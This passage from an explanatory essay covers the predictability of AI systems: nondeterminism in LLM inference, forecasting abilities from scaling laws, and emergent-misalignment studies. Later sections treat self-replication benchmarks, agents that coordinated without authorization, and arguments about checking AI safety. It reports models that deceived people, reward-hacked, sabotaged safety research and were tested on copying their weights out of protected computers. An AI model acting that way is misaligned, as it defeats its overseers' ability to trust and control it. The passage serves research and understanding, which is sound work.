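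But the stable design can't do everything that the chaotic one can. The fixed point is at 1 − 1/r and is stable only when r is between 1 and 3, so no stable design holds x at 0.7436. That value requires r = 3.9 and a controller that runs continuously. A chaotic system also gives its controller a choice of many orbits, while a stable one tends to resist being moved. Whether predictability is worth these limits depends on what the system is for.

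Designers can make an aircraft more agile by reducing its natural stability, but the safety of everyone on board then depends on the controller. A typical training aircraft tends to return to level flight by itself if the pilot lets go of the controls. NASA's experimental X-29, which first flew in 1984, was so unstable that no pilot could have flown it unaided. Its computers corrected its flight up to 40 times a second. Because the pilot's safety depended on them, the X-29 carried three main flight computers with backups.

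AI Impacts notes that traffic can develop stop-and-go waves and may even vary chaotically, and that engineers try to design roads where this doesn't happen. They can do this without predicting any particular jam.

A builder who wants unpredictable behaviour for its own sake can sometimes run it inside a predictable system. Making Tierra's programs more predictable would have defeated Ray's purpose, but before starting the experiment he could examine what the virtual computer running them allowed them to do.

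## Trained AI systems: repeatable outputs and unforeseen behaviour

Ray could examine Tierra's virtual computer before he used it because he had written it himself. Nobody chooses the rules that a large language model follows one by one. Engineers write a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. After training, the weights stay fixed and the model calculates its answers from them by ordinary arithmetic. Language models are a good test of the original argument because they run in finite steps that their builders can inspect but mostly cannot interpret.

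### Why the same question gets different answers

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It usually picks at random, with more probable tokens having a better chance. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that this random choice is deterministic too once the random seed, the model, the text and the way the computer does its arithmetic are fixed. Users can also remove the random choice by turning a setting called the temperature down to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. The same question should then always get the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

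Part of the explanation is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of an addition can depend on its order. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, for example:

```
 (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004   →   1.00 + 0.004   →   1.00
 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004)   →   1.00 + 0.008   →   1.01
```

Such differences matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model answered the same question twice. Where the answers diverged, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two runs therefore produced different words, and from then on each was continuing a different text.

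In one study, researchers ran four models on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, with the models always picking the most likely token. One small model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. Most of the variation disappeared when the researchers used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

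Because of rounding, the order in which a processor adds numbers affects the result. In a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He and others at the company argued that this order changes mainly because a server groups requests from many users into batches (quoted in Willison, 2025). The batch size varies with demand and affects how the processor divides up its sums, and therefore the order in which it adds the numbers. Many engineers had blamed the processor's parallel threads, which can finish in an unpredictable order. He's group disagreed because the calculation behind a typical answer rarely contains a step that depends on which thread finishes first.

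The server can be deterministic for a given batch and still give each user answers that vary. For a single user, the server is an open system because other people's requests are an input that the user cannot see.

He and his colleagues rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size. They then asked a model called Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. Nowrin, in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a set of slides about the post, gives the results:

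| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers | 80 | 1 |
| Copies of the most common answer | 78 | 1,000 |

Before the change, all the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and began to diverge at the 103rd.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a follow-up by another team, using a smaller model. In one test, 50 trials produced 18 distinct answers in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode was about 34% slower on average, compared with the 61.5% slowdown Thinking Machines had reported. The team could also repeat randomly sampled answers by attaching a seed to each request, and with collaborators it got identical results from two separate training runs.

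### Repeatable but not foreseen

After fixing the order of the model's sums, the engineers could be confident that the 1,001st answer would match the first. But they had learned nothing new about the model's weights, so they still had to run it to find out what the first answer would be.

They could not have looked the answer up in a complete list either, because there are far too many possible questions to try. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of 20 tokens. Nor could they safely infer the answer to one question from the answer to a slightly different one. In *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues report that models which seemed perfectly reliable on standard questions often failed on paraphrased or reordered versions of them. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), which studies how answers change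 with the number format, adds that "a repeatable but wrong model remains wrong".

Joshi and colleagues go further and argue that making models deterministic is harmful. One of their reasons is that testers who see only one answer to each question will miss rare, dangerous ones. Suppose a model answers a question harmfully once in 200 samples. A tester who samples one answer will probably see nothing wrong, but one who samples 1,000 has a 99.3% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

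This is a good argument for asking a question many times and against always picking the most likely token, but not against determinism. A tester can give each of the 1,000 requests a different recorded seed, which produces the full variety of answers and still allows exact replay. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish three kinds of repeatability: identical text every time, the same range of answers with the same frequencies, and answers that differ in wording but agree in meaning. For most users the last two matter more.

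### Does the noise make a model life-like?

*Indeterminism in Large Language Models* interprets the variation very differently. It proposes that tiny rounding differences, amplified by chaos inside the network, give each conversation a course that nobody can repeat. The paper calls such a process "mortal". On this view, nothing can matter to a program that people can restore exactly, because it has nothing to lose, whereas an organism cannot be restored and has to keep itself going. The paper also suggests that noise may explain some of the models' surprising abilities and may be a step towards life-like autonomy.

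They also propose a test, which a system passes if it has irreducible randomness and still behaves in a consistently meaningful way that suits its situation. It fails if people can remove the randomness without affecting its behaviour.

The Thinking Machines experiment suggests that ordinary language models fail the test for autonomy. The engineers removed the variation in the model's output, and it still wrote about Feynman. This evidence is incomplete because they did not set out to compare the quality of its answers before and after. But the variation is also a poor candidate for autonomy because it came from changes in how many other people were using the server, which had nothing to do with the model keeping itself going.

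Defenders can reply that exact synchrony may be impractical for models spread over thousands of processors, and that noise may have helped during training even if it does not help during use. They cite work from the 1990s in which adding noise to a simulation made evolved robot controllers more robust in the real world. But the usefulness of variation is weak evidence that a system needs to be unrepeatable, because pseudo-random noise can serve the same purpose, as the mutations in Avida did, and anyone who keeps the seed can repeat it.

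### Forecasting a model's abilities

Developers can forecast one property of a model well before they train it. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of real text, and it usually falls smoothly as developers use more computation. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in 2023 that it had predicted the final loss of its model GPT-4 from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It fitted a curve of the form

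```
 loss = a × C^b + c
```

where C is the amount of computation, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation the developers used.

Particular skills are harder to forecast. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems, but it reported that the trend on another test reversed. Larger models had been doing worse at judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 did much better.

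Some of the difficulty comes from scoring. If an answer has ten tokens and all of them must be right, a model that gets each token right independently with probability p succeeds with probability p^10:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Gradual improvement in predicting each token can therefore look like a sudden new skill. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" when larger models had them, smaller ones lacked them, and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps resulted from all-or-nothing scoring and disappeared under more gradual scoring.

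This reply explains why a curve may look abrupt, but a user who needs the whole answer to be right still cares about the all-or-nothing score. Even smooth trends can be unreliable. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data on how skills improve with scale and found a close fit to a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Joshi and colleagues report that some abilities appear abruptly with scale when experimenters sample many answers, but seem not to appear at all when they look only at the most likely one.

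The loss is an average over a lot of text. Like July's average temperature, it can be predictable even when the details are not. A developer who knows the loss of next year's model to three decimal places may still not know whether that model will be able to break into a computer.

### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model's behaviour in ways that researchers do not foresee. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, on requests for code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users in these examples had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. The model then gave malicious advice, deceived people and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment", where misalignment means behaviour that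 conflicts with what a model's developers intend.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives the model's original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a security course. It also disappeared when the code was secure. The effect therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the flaws as well as the flaws themselves.

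In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who worked on the study, says he knew of no theory that had predicted the result. His team also ran what he calls a little survey, asking people to predict the result without telling them it was surprising, and they did not expect it. Evans doesn't give the number of respondents, so the survey can't establish how widespread the surprise was. But it avoids one weakness of the anecdotes from digital evolution, because the researchers collected the predictions before the respondents knew the outcome.

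In a more realistic experiment, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks, some of which allowed it to cheat. As the model learned to cheat, it also developed unrelated bad behaviour, and in a real software project it tried to sabotage safety research. Evans also describes models that Anthropic had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that its staff could measure what a model without safeguards could do. These models turned out to have some malicious tendencies that Anthropic had not intended and did not know about while its staff were using them. Because nobody had set this up as an experiment, it was closer to an accident than training a model on deliberately insecure code.

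### Could anyone have predicted it?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data, and that people can predict where it will appear. They used the following procedure:

1. They ran the original model on the fine-tuning examples, recorded the activity in its middle layers, and averaged the records to get a central point.
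2. They did the same for each of 822 test questions and measured how far each question lay from that point.
3. They fine-tuned the model and had another model score its answers for "evilness" on a scale from 0 to 100.

The closer a question was to the centre, the more evil the answers tended to be. Across twelve combinations of models and training sets, the correlation averaged −0.73, where −1 means that distance ranked the questions perfectly and 0 means that it didn't help. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its scores on particular questions afterwards.

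The figure of −0.73 overstates how accurate individual predictions are. Li and colleagues grouped up to 20 questions of similar distance and averaged their scores, which removes much of the scatter, and they reported the layer that gave the best result. The method also predicts *which* questions will bring out bad answers after training that researchers already know is harmful, so a developer who had the insecure code in 2024 would have had no reason to measure these distances.

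Researchers still disagree about the cause. One popular explanation is that the model adopts a bad character, or persona, because a generally malicious assistant fits the insecure code better than one that is malicious only about code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this with an experiment on a pattern of internal activity that one model had before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

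Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. When they told models to act evil, distance from the training data made no difference to the answers. They also found that the internal change produced by bad medical advice was almost unrelated to the one produced by insecure code. The two studies may be compatible. A persona could produce the effect while the training data determine which questions trigger it, but neither study tests this.

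Other work makes the effect look more fragile and harder to guard against. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but that the cure depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers equalised the lengths, they could make the model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Li and colleagues found that reformatting the training examples without changing their content roughly halved the effect on average.

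*Position* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on unusual aesthetic tastes and on scatological preferences, neither of them malicious. Among the coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5% respectively were misaligned, similar to the 4% another study found after fine-tuning on insecure code. A developer who removed every malicious example from the training data could therefore still be surprised by the model's behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single rate hides which kinds of bad behaviour have changed, and says the reason for the broad effect is still contested.

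The effect was "emergent" in Chalmers's loose sense, because it surprised the people who found it, though it will become less so as researchers learn to expect it. It is probably not emergent in Bedau's stricter sense, which rules out shortcuts, because Li and colleagues have found at least a rough one. They are right to object to treating the effect as magic, but an explanation found after the first misaligned model appeared can help only with later models.

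### Copying, coordination and energy

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured some of the skills a model would need to copy itself without human help. Its RepliBench tests, published in 2025, contain 86 tasks in 20 families. They cover obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights out of a protected computer, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. Given ten attempts at each task, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent computers and write programs that spread, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies.

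In December 2025 the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. The tests measured whether models could carry out parts of the process in controlled settings where people told them what to do. The institute had not found models trying to copy themselves unprompted.

Jaeger regards AI systems as tools whose goals always come from people, and these tests are consistent with his view. The self-copying programs that arose from random bytes are harder to describe as tools because nobody asked them to copy anything, though they could do little besides copy themselves. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents had coordinated with one another during a test in ways nobody had authorised. This is also consistent with Jaeger's view, since a person who gives a tool a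 goal may not have chosen, or even imagined, the means it uses.

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) thinks that people worry too much about intelligence. Like Jaeger, he traces real agency to an organism's need to maintain itself, but he believes machines might acquire it. Bacteria and zebra mussels spread without planning, and he argues that a machine could do the same if it could capture energy and produce its own replacements. People might create such "biodigital agents" deliberately or by accident, well before anyone built a superintelligent machine. He recommends engineering standards to stop machines from taking energy directly from their surroundings, audits of energy use to detect unknown agents, and containment methods borrowed from epidemiology.

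Biology strongly supports the claim that something can be invasive without being clever, and Tierra's parasites showed the same thing in software. There is much less evidence that such agents are likely to appear. Hossaini's examples include digital systems modelled on bees and slime mould and a simple robot that learned to avoid obstacles, but none of them reproduces. He asks whether the internet might already be a primordial soup, and answers that nobody knows. The internet differs importantly from the soup of random bytes because ordinary computers do not routinely run random data as programs or let every program overwrite its neighbours.

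His proposed standard would also miss the most obvious way for software to get energy. A program that spread across rented or stolen computers would not need to collect sunlight or fuel, because it could use electricity that the computers' owners pay for. Energy audits might still detect it if it used enough power to stand out.

### Can anyone check that an AI is safe?

In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent AI, because no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the proof in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. It is the same as the earlier argument about deleting files, except that the AI harms people instead. The AI simulates an arbitrary program and starts harming people if that program stops, so a perfect checker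 for harm would solve the halting problem.

The proof is correct but, like Rice's theorem, it rules out only a checker that works for every program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that, by the same reasoning, no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will always behave like a calculator. Engineers still build reliable calculators because they choose designs they can check. Jaime Sevilla and John Burden argued similarly in 2021 that the result does not apply to AI systems whose harmful behaviour doesn't depend on running arbitrary programs.

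Gabriel Melo and colleagues developed this idea in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They agree that no method can check every possible AI model. They propose building models only from operations already proved safe, and requiring every run to finish. It is difficult to find operations that are both provably safe and useful enough.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that developers can restrict themselves in this way and still build what they want. A language model with unlimited external storage can run any program, and they expect any highly intelligent system to have this ability. They therefore think developers must show that a system can be powerful without it.

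The main obstacle for today's models, though, is the number of possible questions rather than undecidability. A model calculates each token in a limited number of steps, so that calculation always ends. If the question and the answer both have a maximum length, a tester could in principle try every question to find out whether any produces a given dangerous answer, but there are far too many to try in practice. For a model that works in a loop with other software and websites, the tester would also need to know what those would send back.

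#### Do safety checks require self-prediction?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that no simple procedure can predict whether a particular system will act safely, if that system is intelligent enough. They say an intelligent system cannot be certain of the result of its own deliberation in advance, because it has to weigh the reasons first. If a simple procedure could predict the result, the system could run it on itself and know the result without deliberating, which they think is impossible.

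Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that they cannot derive their first premise from anything more basic. Their argument also moves too quickly from predicting a limit on an action to predicting the action. Suppose a chess program's code allows only legal moves. Anyone who understands the code can prove that the next move will be legal. The program could use the same proof, but it would still have to search for a good move. They could reply that harm is much harder to define than an illegal move, because it depends on an action's consequences. This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't show that an intelligent system is unpredictable in every respect that matters.

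They argue more persuasively that people need some kind of prediction, because training doesn't reveal which goal a system has learned. People therefore can't rely on knowing its goals, as the novice watching a grandmaster could. In their example, a robot learns to find a red square in a maze. Its trainers think it has learned to solve mazes, but it has learned to prefer red ground, so when it gets hold of some red paint, it starts painting the floor.

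They conclude that prediction is more fundamental than giving an AI system the right goals. Feedback can reduce how much people need to predict, if they can measure what matters and respond in time. But the robot's trainers measured whether it reached the red square, which would not have revealed a problem until the robot found the paint.
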